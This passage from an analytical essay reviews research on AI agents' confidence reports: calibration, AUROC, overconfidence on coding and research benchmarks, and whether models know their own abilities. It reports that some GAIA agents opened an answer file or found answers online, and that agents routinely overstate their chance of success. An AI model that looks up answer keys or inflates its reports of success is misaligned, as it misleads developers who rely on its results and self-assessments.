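*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the developer's situation. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software issues whose fixes change 107 lines across four files on average. A fresh agent built on the same model estimated the chance that the attempt would succeed or had succeeded. It had read-only access to the code so that it couldn't look at the test results.

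After reading the finished patches, the GPT agent predicted a 73% success rate on average, but the actual rate was 35%. Gemini predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude predicted 61% and achieved 27%. The next table gives the AUROCs at each stage, with 95% intervals where Kaddour and colleagues report them.

| Time of the estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
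| Before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| A quarter of the way | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Halfway | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Three quarters | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Finished patch | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| Finished patch, with a prompt to find bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the work than after reading the patch, although they had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes the reviewer more confident and draws its attention away from how hard the task was. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the forecasting agent gave a 45% chance of success, because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting that it couldn't look up. The reviewer saw a tidy patch and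 gave it an 82% chance, but it failed.

The evidence for a general effect is weak, though. The differences for the three models are between 0.02 and 0.09, and none is statistically significant. Even with no real effect, all three differences would have the same sign one time in four.

The Brier scores, where lower is better, are less ambiguous. Reporting 35%, the GPT agent's success rate, for every patch would give a score of 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.23. The agent's own reviews scored 0.40. For Gemini the two figures are 0.17 and 0.65, and for Claude 0.20 and 0.36. The forecasts before the work and the bug-finding reviews also did worse than the constant for all three models. A developer who knows her agent's past success rate would do better to use that number than to use any of these reports unadjusted.

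Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. One patch that failed was a small, sensible-looking addition to the book catalogue Open Library. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success, while the bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would drop the new field and gave it 25%. The bug-finding review cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary one.

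Such a prompt could help by lowering the reviewer's estimates for all patches or by lowering them more for bad patches, but only the second would help the developer choose which patches to read. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount on good and bad patches (11 and 12 percentage points). Gemini's fell by 5 points on good patches and 18 on bad ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. With so few successes, the difference between good and bad patches is not statistically significant for either Gemini or Claude.

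For GPT, Kaddour and colleagues found that Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews gave an ECE of 0.01. This low ECE is of limited use because, with an AUROC of 0.58, the correction probably moves most reports close to 35%, much like Agent A's.

Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether reviewers favour patches from their own model, using 25 tasks. On average, GPT gave its own patches 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. They describe this as self-preference in GPT and the opposite in Gemini. But both reviewers rated GPT's patches higher, and GPT's patches succeeded more often in the main experiment, so the ratings may reflect a difference in patch quality and not self-preference.

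### Better calibration in newer models

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents rate their confidence in each finished run from 0 to 100. The agents could look back over the whole conversation when giving the rating. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, calculation or reading files. In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent handles requests such as refunds and flight changes, and succeeds if it leaves the booking database in the right state.

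Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models on both benchmarks. Discrimination (AUROC) generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it was worse in some of the newest models. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that failure is easier to recognise on τ-bench because the agent has a limited set of actions and a simulated customer who may object. On the open web, an agent can go wrong in many more ways without noticing.

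The team's results pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* have figures for the oldest model and two recent ones. The last column is a calculation for comparison.

| Model | Released | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE if it always reported 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.411 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
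| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.567 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.720 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The ECE fell by a factor of six, but an agent that reported 90% after every run would have shown almost the same improvement. As agents succeed more often, their accuracy rises toward their confidence, and the calibration error shrinks even if they are no better at judging their own reliability. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that post-training has become better at reducing overconfidence. A lower ECE isn't enough to establish this, though it may be true of some models. On GAIA, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

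Reporting the same confidence every time couldn't produce the rise in AUROC, but the rise is based on very few cases. There are 26 tasks, and the published accuracies correspond to 78 attempts, or three per task, although the paper describes five. GPT-5.5 would then have failed 16 times. If we treat the attempts as independent, which probably understates the uncertainty, the 95% interval for its AUROC runs from roughly 0.59 to 0.85, and its lead over GPT-5.2 is less than two standard errors. An appendix describes most models' confidence on τ-bench as no better than random for choosing which runs to trust, with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 as modest exceptions.

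The paper's formula for AUROC counts only the pairs in which the success has strictly higher confidence than the failure, so ties get no credit. Agent A would score 0 instead of 0.5. If the team's code follows the formula, models that repeat the same few numbers score lower than they should.

The Princeton team's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, averages results across the two benchmarks. The 15 AUROCs range from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, has an AUROC of 0.54, the same as an agent with 27.9% accuracy.

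Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy and improved the confidence measures more than any other aspect of reliability. Calibration improved the most, since marking errors can make an agent look overconfident.

On GAIA, the agents could open a file that contained the answers, and some found copies online. An agent that has looked up the answer is usually right and has good reason to be confident, so these leaks could make confidence look more informative than it is. The team closed these loopholes for the final version of the paper.

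### When confidence becomes informative

Barkan and colleagues expected an agent to judge its chances better as it learned more about the task. In their third experiment, five OpenAI models and five Claude models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software issues, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the model estimated the chance that it would resolve the issue. It gave one more estimate after submitting its solution.

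Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submission than at the first step: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. The Claude Sonnet models' AUROC rose early on, then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, so the gap between the two gradually narrowed. For several of them, AUROC recovered when the final prompt asked them to assess the submitted work. Every Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. The reasoning models did no better than the other models.

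In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, confidence mostly fell during the work. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. The later estimate was below its true success rate of 27%, an exception to the general overconfidence. The drop was not a useful warning of failure, because Claude's estimates fell by an average of 46 points in attempts that succeeded and 38 points in attempts that failed.

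The two experiments used different Claude models and different questions. Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the task, while Kaddour and colleagues gave a partial record of the attempt to a new agent and told it to look for signs of confusion. A general rise or fall in confidence during a task may therefore depend more on the prompt than on how the attempt is going.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, found a much sharper change at the end of a task. They tested five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on research questions: 200 from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, 289 from its Chinese counterpart, and 157 expert-level ones from Humanity's Last Exam. Each agent could search the web and read pages, using up to 80 tool calls. It tried every question eight times and stated its confidence at every step.

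At the final step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 over the 15 combinations of model and question set, with a range of 0.74 to 0.92. Measures based on token probabilities were clearly worse. The most consistent one, the highest uncertainty at any single token in the attempt, averaged about 0.70. Other ways of summarising token probabilities across an attempt beat final stated confidence in only one of the 15 combinations. For two of the models, Li and colleagues also compared stated confidence with agreement between the eight attempts, which takes eight times as much compute. Stated confidence did better on both sets of web questions and worse on Humanity's Last Exam.

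Halfway through an attempt, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. A trained classifier that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone. The agents were overconfident throughout. Their average confidence was 77% at the halfway point and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded.

### Why early confidence is a poor guide

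Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search and starts another. In one of their examples, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, reporting 70% confidence and then 65%. Its confidence fell to 60% when it switched to the Nobel clue. It was least confident, at 55%, when it combined the clues, but that search led to the right person and the agent's confidence rose to 95%.

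To find where agents switched approaches, the researchers searched the records for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp attempts, with an average of 8.5 per attempt. The true figures are probably higher, because the search missed about a quarter of the switches when checked against human annotations. In the five steps before an attempt's last switch, the correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 in every combination of model and question set, but five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

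There are two reasons to be careful with this explanation. An agent that has found the answer has no reason to switch again, so the last switch partly marks when the search succeeded. The steps after the last switch also come late in the task, when confidence is more informative anyway. Separating these effects would require comparing steps at the same distance from the end, with and without a recent switch.

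The other reason is the wording of the prompts, which may partly explain the low halfway AUROCs. The main prompt asked how likely the current step was to find relevant information. Li and colleagues tried two alternatives on one model and saw the same pattern, but both asked whether the current path would lead to the right answer. An agent that doubts its current search and is ready to drop it should give a low number, even if it will probably succeed in the end. Barkan and colleagues asked the more useful question of whether the agent would eventually complete the task.

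Path switching does fit the results on command-line tasks. Li and colleagues gave three of their models 89 such tasks from Terminal-Bench, where an agent's commands can change files and are harder to abandon than a web search. Half of the attempts contained a switch, and confidence was more informative much earlier.

| Model | Tasks | AUROC at 20% | At 50% | At 70% | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
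| Qwen3.5-27B | Research | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.532 | 0.855 |
| | Terminal-Bench | 0.674 | 0.655 | 0.710 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Research | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.851 |
| | Terminal-Bench | 0.760 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| GLM-4.7 | Research | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.852 |
| | Terminal-Bench | 0.660 | 0.717 | 0.716 | 0.789 |

Nobody knows these percentages until an attempt ends, so anyone trying to stop failing attempts early would have to use the step number instead.

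A second model can sometimes detect likely failure before the agent reports it. Li and colleagues had GLM-5.1 read the records of GLM-4.7's BrowseComp attempts and look for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the attempts, this monitor had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence had the higher AUROC, at 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the monitor.

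### Retry after the answer

If an agent's confidence is informative only at the end of an attempt, it makes sense to wait until then to act on it. Li and colleagues compared two ways of responding to low confidence. In one, the agent stopped to reflect and make a new plan whenever its confidence fell below 80% during the attempt. In the other, it finished the attempt and started again from scratch if its final confidence was below 90%, up to a limit of ten attempts. The prompt for each new attempt included a warning that the previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy with both models and on all three sets of questions.

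Confidence below 90% predicts failure fairly well at the end of an attempt but barely at all halfway through. Of the attempts below 90% at the halfway point, 64% went on to fail, compared with 62% of all attempts. At the end, 88% of the attempts below 90% were failures, and they made up 76% of all failures. Per 100 attempts, retrying those that ended below 90% would redo about 47 failures and 6 correct answers, and leave about 15 wrong answers undetected.

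Apart from these two methods, the researchers tested only an agent with no intervention, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the confidence reports and how much from having several attempts. Restarting the same number of attempts at random would be a useful comparison.

Li and colleagues rightly limit their advice to research tasks. A web search has no lasting effects, so an agent can discard a bad attempt and start again, but a customer-service agent can't do that after refunding the wrong passenger. A confidence report that becomes informative only after the last step comes too late to prevent that kind of mistake.

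### Why patches and research questions give such different results

Reviews of finished patches had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58 in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, while final confidence on research questions had an average AUROC of 0.85 in Li and colleagues'. A developer would ignore her agent's confidence if she read only the first result, but might rely on it if she read only the second. At least four differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

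Chance is the easiest explanation to check. With 100 tasks and only 22 to 35 successes per model, Kaddour and colleagues could not measure AUROC precisely. Their intervals reach 0.70 for GPT's reviews and 0.67 for Claude's, so the agents' confidence may be somewhat informative even though the estimates are near chance level. But both intervals exclude 0.85, so a larger sample might narrow the gap but would be unlikely to close it.

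The Terminal-Bench results count against the idea that agents are simply worse at judging code, since the three models ended with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.87 there. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), in which four models rated their finished runs, also counts against it, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.83 on SWE-bench Verified, the same set of software issues that Barkan and colleagues used. Task type is a doubtful explanation for the results on research questions too, because newer models showed no clear progress in discrimination on GAIA, which also consists of questions that require research.

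How well an agent can predict its success may depend more on how visible failures are than on whether the task involves code. An agent looking for a headmaster who fits three clues can usually tell whether it has found one, but a patch can pass every test the agent knows about and still fail the hidden tests. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, the average AUROC was only 0.72 on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, where failed runs tend to show no obvious errors. On ScienceWorld, which simulates simple science experiments, the four values were between 0.85 and 0.94.

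The raters also had different information. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewer received the task and the patch, with read-only access to the code. In the other experiments, the agent that did the work rated its own run, so it had seen the error messages, the failed commands and the fixes that didn't work the first time. This could easily account for a large part of the gap. However, the agents that read partial records for Kaddour and colleagues saw some of this history and still had AUROCs of only 0.49 to 0.64, which is evidence against that explanation. SWE-bench Pro is also harder than SWE-bench Verified, and the models differed. Nobody in these studies changed only the rater. A small study could do so by asking both the agent that wrote a patch and a fresh reviewer to rate it, for a few hundred patches.

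The remaining difference is the mix of easy and hard tasks. Li and colleagues sorted GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions into three groups by how many of the eight attempts succeeded. The agent's success rate was 5% on the hard questions, 50% on the medium ones and 91% on the easy ones. If each group supplied a third of the attempts, confidence reports that reflected only a question's group, and nothing about how the attempt went, would have an AUROC of 0.88.

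This is a rough upper bound, because the researchers formed the groups from the outcomes, which no agent could know. It still means that an AUROC of 0.85 could come mostly from recognising easy questions. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* reports a similar pattern for a second, 14-billion-parameter agent, which had an AUROC of 0.74 between tasks and 0.65 within them. Kaddour and colleagues also compared different tasks, with one attempt per model at each, so their agents could have earned a high score by recognising easy tasks. They didn't, perhaps because SWE-bench Pro has fewer obviously easy tasks.

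GLM-4.7's confidence did contain information beyond a question's difficulty group. Five steps after the last switch, its AUROC was 0.74 among the hard questions, 0.82 among the medium ones and 0.77 among the easy ones. But difficulty also varies within each group. The hard group includes questions that the agent never answered correctly and others that it answered correctly in two of eight attempts. Confidence that was merely higher on the second kind would raise the AUROC without containing any information about a particular attempt.

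## Does a model know its own abilities or only which tasks are hard?

An agent can get a good Type 2 AUROC without knowing anything about itself. Suppose half of the developer's bugs are easy and half are hard, and her agent fixes 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. It reports 80% confidence on every easy bug and 20% on every hard one. These reports are perfectly calibrated, and their AUROC is 0.80. Now suppose a second agent has the same success rates and reports confidence the same way, but fails on different bugs. She could swap the two agents' reports without changing either score, because each report depends only on whether the bug is easy or hard.

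An agent with self-knowledge would be more confident on the bugs that it can fix but other agents can't. Kadavath and colleagues found only a small effect of this kind in two models. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested 20 models and found almost no effect.

### One scale with different thresholds

The models came from seven developers and ranged from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The six benchmarks, with 421 to 1,000 questions each, covered factual recall, exam knowledge, law, two levels of mathematics and scientific programming. Moran and Whiting took the factual questions from SQuAD, a reading test, and removed its passages. They asked each model for a yes or no on whether it could answer a question, and had it attempt the question separately.

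The ordinary correlation between two models' yes-or-no answers can be low even when the models agree about which questions are harder. Suppose 100 questions are ordered by apparent difficulty, and a bold model says yes to the easiest 90 while a cautious model says yes to the easiest 10. The models agree completely about the order, but the correlation between their answers is only 0.11. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation. It assumes that each model has a hidden, normally distributed score for every question and says yes when the score passes the model's own threshold, which is much like the criterion in signal detection theory. It then estimates the correlation between the hidden scores, which is 1 for the bold and cautious models.

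They calculated this correlation for every pair of models. Then they used a form of factor analysis to find the one scale that accounted for as much of the variation as possible, a second scale for what was left, and so on. To see how strong a scale could look by chance, they shuffled each model's answers among the questions 100 times and repeated the calculation.

On factual recall, a single scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence, and the next scale accounted for far less. One scale also dominated on the exam and law questions, though it explained less of the variation. The models' confidence reports therefore largely matched on which questions were hard, and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before a model answered no. No single scale stood out in mathematics or programming, but the method's assumptions did not hold there, and Moran and Whiting treat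 those results as exploratory.

A shared confidence scale would be useful if the models' successes followed the same scale. Their successes on factual recall also fell mostly along one scale, which accounted for about 68% of the variation, but the two scales matched poorly. Their correlation was 0.59 over all the factual questions and 0.23 over the contested ones, where the models disagreed substantially about both the answer and their confidence. Some of that drop occurs because removing the extremes lowers almost any correlation. But on the law questions, the correlation was only 0.04 even with every question included.

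### When one model is more confident than another

The variation that the shared scale doesn't explain could be noise or self-knowledge. To find out which, Moran and Whiting compared pairs of models to see whether the more confident one did better. For each question, they recorded how the two models differed in confidence (one said yes and the other no, or they agreed) and in results. They correlated the two sets of differences using Kendall's τ-b, a rank correlation that allows for ties. A value of 1 would mean the models differed in confidence exactly as they differed in success.

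The average was 0.037 on factual recall, 0.025 on the harder mathematics benchmark and 0.072 on the easier one. Even these small values could arise without the models knowing anything about particular questions. If model A is better than model B at everything and also says yes more often, A will tend to be both more confident and more successful. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except the easier mathematics one.

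That exception came from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training. The median τ for these pairs was 0.129, while pairs in which both models or neither had it showed no significant relationship. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first, then based their answer on how the attempt went. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because the model is using the ability it was asked to assess. The distinction can matter to a developer because a trial attempt takes about as much compute as the work itself, and an agent can't make one before an action that it can't undo.

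They also tested how well three signals predicted whether a model would be right. The first was the model's own yes-or-no answer, averaged over 20 repetitions. The second was the average answer of all the models. The third was a simple classifier fitted to known results. It used features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as length and the number of words like "maybe" and "stuck". The table gives the AUROCs.

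| Questions | Model | Own confidence | All models' average | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |
| Factual recall | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| Exam knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| Mathematics, easier | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Mathematics, harder | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
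| Programming | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |

The average confidence of all 20 models usually predicted a model's success better than its own confidence did. This doesn't rule out self-knowledge, because averaging also cancels out many individual errors. The classifier's result on law suggests that the text contained information the model's yes-or-no answer didn't use, but that information could also be about how hard the tasks were rather than about the model's own ability.

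The study's main weakness is that a yes or no can't express a small difference in confidence. Moran and Whiting acknowledge that taking one answer at temperature 0 hides a model's uncertainty, and that removing the passages may have left some questions ambiguous or unanswerable. Their results are strong evidence that such reports don't reflect much self-knowledge, but a finer scale might reveal a little.

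### The same pattern in other behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found something similar when they asked 12 models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure or break a policy. Even when a model was given the exact test items, its predictions about itself correlated only weakly with its behaviour, at 0.24 on average. Its predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did about as well, at 0.28. A model's predictions about itself matched other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (a difference of 0.02 in correlation). Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not clearly better than smaller models at predicting their own behaviour.

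Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in which exam subjects a model found hard was specific to that model, which would leave it little to know about itself beyond which subjects models generally find hard. On two tests of whether agents break policy, most of the variation was specific to the model. Models predicted themselves better than they predicted agents in general on these tests (0.11 and 0.22, against −0.09 and 0.02). But the average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers on the first test (0.24) and about as well on the second (0.21).

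A model's activations may contain some self-knowledge that its reports don't express. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would be right, using its activations from before it answered. Probes trained on a different model's activations did about as well overall, because the models were right or wrong together on 75% to 80% of questions. On factual questions where only one model was right, probes trained on the model's own activations predicted better, typically by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. They had no advantage in mathematics.

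### Answer or delegate

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests models through their choices instead of asking for their confidence. It adapts experiments in which animals can skip a trial when they are unsure. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on 50 questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, with the goal of maximizing the team's correct answers. A model that can judge its own knowledge should keep the questions it knows and delegate the others.

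Ackerman tested 17 models on science and factual questions, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. He had already given the models the same questions in an ordinary test, so he knew which ones each model could answer. He then calculated a partial correlation between getting a question right in that test and choosing to answer it in the game, which is the correlation that remains after removing what other variables can predict. Those variables included the question's topic and length and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. For models with available token probabilities, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

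Many models had a positive partial correlation, but the highest was 0.3, and few models had a positive one on all four sets of questions. Newer models generally did better. Ackerman also replaced correctness with a more direct measure of the model's uncertainty, which was how evenly it had spread its token probabilities over the answer options. The correlation then reached almost 0.5.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's delegation decisions raised the team's accuracy above that of the better partner working alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Surface features often predicted a model's decisions as well as its own uncertainty did, and some of these features misled it. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often than other questions, although they were better than average at them. Some models, especially OpenAI's, were also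 reluctant to delegate even to a perfect teammate.

Ackerman says that he can't be certain he removed every surface cue, and that developers may have trained some models to know which kinds of question they are bad at. His controls also don't include how other models did on each question. A question can look ordinary to people and still be hard for language models in general. His results are therefore compatible with Moran and Whiting's, since a model could delegate well using a sense of difficulty that all the models share. Adding other models' accuracy to the controls would test this.

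### Predicting one's own answers

The best-known evidence that models have private information about themselves is in *Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024). They trained a model to predict simple properties of its own answers, such as the second character of its reply to a prompt. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the training examples were the only source of information, the second model should predict the first model's answers to new kinds of prompt as well as the first model does.

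Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% when Llama predicted it. More examples didn't close the gap. After further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched its new behaviour (35.4%) better than its old behaviour (21.7%), although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour.

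Binder and colleagues report several limits to this result. Before the training, the models did little better than guessing the most common answer. Even afterwards, they failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when challenged (74.5% against 76.5%), and the training didn't consistently improve other kinds of self-knowledge.

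Later studies disagree about whether the advantage is general. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage when two 8-billion-parameter models learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its answer internally and then read off the property. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept this as privileged access but not as introspection in a stronger sense, which would require the model to represent something about its own state, such as "I guessed this". The difference matters for confidence because a model can tell that its answer will be "Fuji" without knowing whether "Fuji" is right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports no special advantage for a model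 judging its own answers when Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B were trained to predict which exam answers would be correct.

### After the attempt

In most of these experiments, the model gives its judgment before doing the work, but an agent that has finished a task has more evidence to use. *Confidence Comes from Experience* measured a task's difficulty by how many of three other models had solved it, then compared successes and failures only at the same difficulty. This restriction lowered the average AUROC of stated confidence on the three agent benchmarks only from 0.80 to 0.78. On SWE-bench Verified, it fell from 0.77 to 0.72.

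Difficulty still varies within each of this method's four levels, but that variation is unlikely to explain the whole result. The agents' confidence probably reflected how the attempt had gone, which doesn't require self-knowledge either. A separate call to the same model, which only read the record of the attempt, did about as well as the agent itself.

### What a sense of difficulty is good for

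The developer can still use confidence that reflects only difficulty to decide which patches a person should review. Suppose she has 100 patches from the agent that fixes 80% of easy bugs and 20% of hard ones, 50 for easy bugs and 50 for hard ones. If she reads the 50 patches for hard bugs, she finds 40 of the 50 failures, whereas reading 50 at random would find about 25. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the confidence also reflects the agent's own abilities.

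It does make a difference if she has two agents and wants to give each bug to the one more likely to fix it. If both judge difficulty the same way but one has a lower threshold for saying it can fix a bug, that agent will be more confident whenever they disagree. Choosing by confidence would send it all the disputed bugs, even if the other agent is better at them. The agents' past results on similar bugs would be a safer guide.

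The other 10 failures in her 100 patches are on bugs that look easy. Some may be bad luck on a single attempt, and others may come from a weakness specific to this agent, such as misreading one project's date format. Asking a second model how hard those bugs are wouldn't help, because it would rate them as easy too. To find these failures, she would have to check some of the patches the agent was confident about.

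## What happens to confidence reports when conditions change?

Suppose the developer has a good record of her agent's confidence reports and results, all from one project with one set of tools, one prompt and one model version. She will eventually use the agent under other conditions, where the record may no longer apply. Researchers call this difference between test and working conditions a distribution shift.

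Four kinds of change matter for confidence reports. The agent may succeed less often, but its confidence still separates successes from failures as well as before. The work may move to a new subject or language. The tools or environment may change. Or someone may add instructions to the prompt that put pressure on the agent.

### When the agent succeeds less often

Suppose she merges every patch above some confidence threshold, and the threshold passes 80% of the good patches and 20% of the bad ones. With b for the base rate, h for the share of successes that pass and f for the share of failures that pass:

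share of passed patches that are good = bh / [bh + (1 − b)f]

| Base rate | Patches that pass | Good among those that pass | Good among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 94% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 20% | 32% | 50% | 6% |

With two levels of confidence, the Type 2 AUROC is 0.80 in every row because it doesn't depend on the base rate. But in the last row, half the patches she merges unread are bad.

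Calibration also gets worse. An agent that reports 94% confidence for the patches that pass and 50% for the rest is perfectly calibrated when the base rate of success is 80%. When the base rate is 20%, patches with those same reports succeed only 50% and 6% of the time, respectively, and the expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.44.

This damage is easy to repair if she knows the new base rate. The odds of success have fallen from 4 to 1 to 1 to 4, so she divides the odds in every report by 16. The 94% report (16 to 1) becomes 50%, and the 50% report becomes 6%. She can even estimate the new base rate before she knows any outcomes, from the share of patches that pass:

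b = (share that pass − f) / (h − f)

If 32% pass, b is 0.12/0.6, or 20%.

All of this assumes that h and f stay the same, and they may not. The agent in the earlier example fixes 80% of easy bugs and 20% of hard ones, and reports 80% and 20% confidence accordingly. With equal numbers of easy and hard bugs, a threshold between the two reports passes 80% of successes (h) and 20% of failures (f). If 90% of the bugs are hard, the agent's success rate falls from 50% to 26%. Of the patches that pass the threshold, 80% are still good, because the agent gives the extra hard bugs low confidence, but the first formula with the old h and f predicts only 58%. The AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.64, because most of the successes are now on hard bugs and get the low report.

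A lower success rate is dangerous mainly when the agent's confidence doesn't fall with it, and the AUROC alone doesn't show whether confidence has fallen.

### A new subject

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 33 models on 1,500 exam questions from MMLU, 250 from each of six subject groups, and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. The table gives the AUROCs.

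| Subject group | Average of 33 models | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 0.889 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 0.619 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 0.754 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 0.623 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 0.485 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 0.573 |

The differences between the averages are modest, but the top and bottom of the ranking are stable. When Cacioli redrew the questions at random 500 times, the applied subjects came first every time, and formal reasoning and natural science each landed in the bottom two more than 90% of the time. Difficulty doesn't explain this in any simple way, because the models were least accurate on the applied subjects. Cacioli suggests, but doesn't test, that questions in law or medicine depend on specific facts that a model either has or lacks, while a model can reach a wrong answer to a formal problem through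 plausible steps.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence is very informative on applied subjects and at chance on natural science, a difference that its overall AUROC of 0.712 does not show. The 95% interval for natural science is narrow (0.470 to 0.497), probably because the model gave nearly all its answers the same top rating, right or wrong, and ties keep the AUROC near 0.5. The interval may be too narrow, because if none of the model's few wrong answers got a low rating, resampling those same answers can't produce one. This model's run also stopped after 981 questions.

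Cacioli warns against relying on any single model's profile. When the questions were randomly split in half, the correlation between a model's two profiles was typically only 0.16. A developer could reasonably conclude from the atlas that she should test confidence on her own kind of work, but she couldn't use it to look up where her model is weak.

Even extracting the ratings can create a false profile. The first version of the atlas gave GPT-oss-120B an AUROC of 0.530 and described it as a distinct kind of failure. But Cacioli's program had filled in a confidence of 50 for the 980 of 1,500 answers where it found no rating. On the 518 usable answers with a real rating, the AUROC is 0.800.

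Specialist medicine is a more extreme case. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports that a model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.781 on questions from the US medical licensing exam, where it answered 72% correctly. On MedXpertQA, a set of specialist questions, it answered 15% correctly and the AUROC was 0.506. Looking things up would have helped most on these questions, adding 11 percentage points of accuracy, but the model's confidence was no help in identifying which ones needed it. Most of the model's few correct answers may have been lucky guesses, like those of Fleming and Lau's observer with a d′ of 0.

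### A new language

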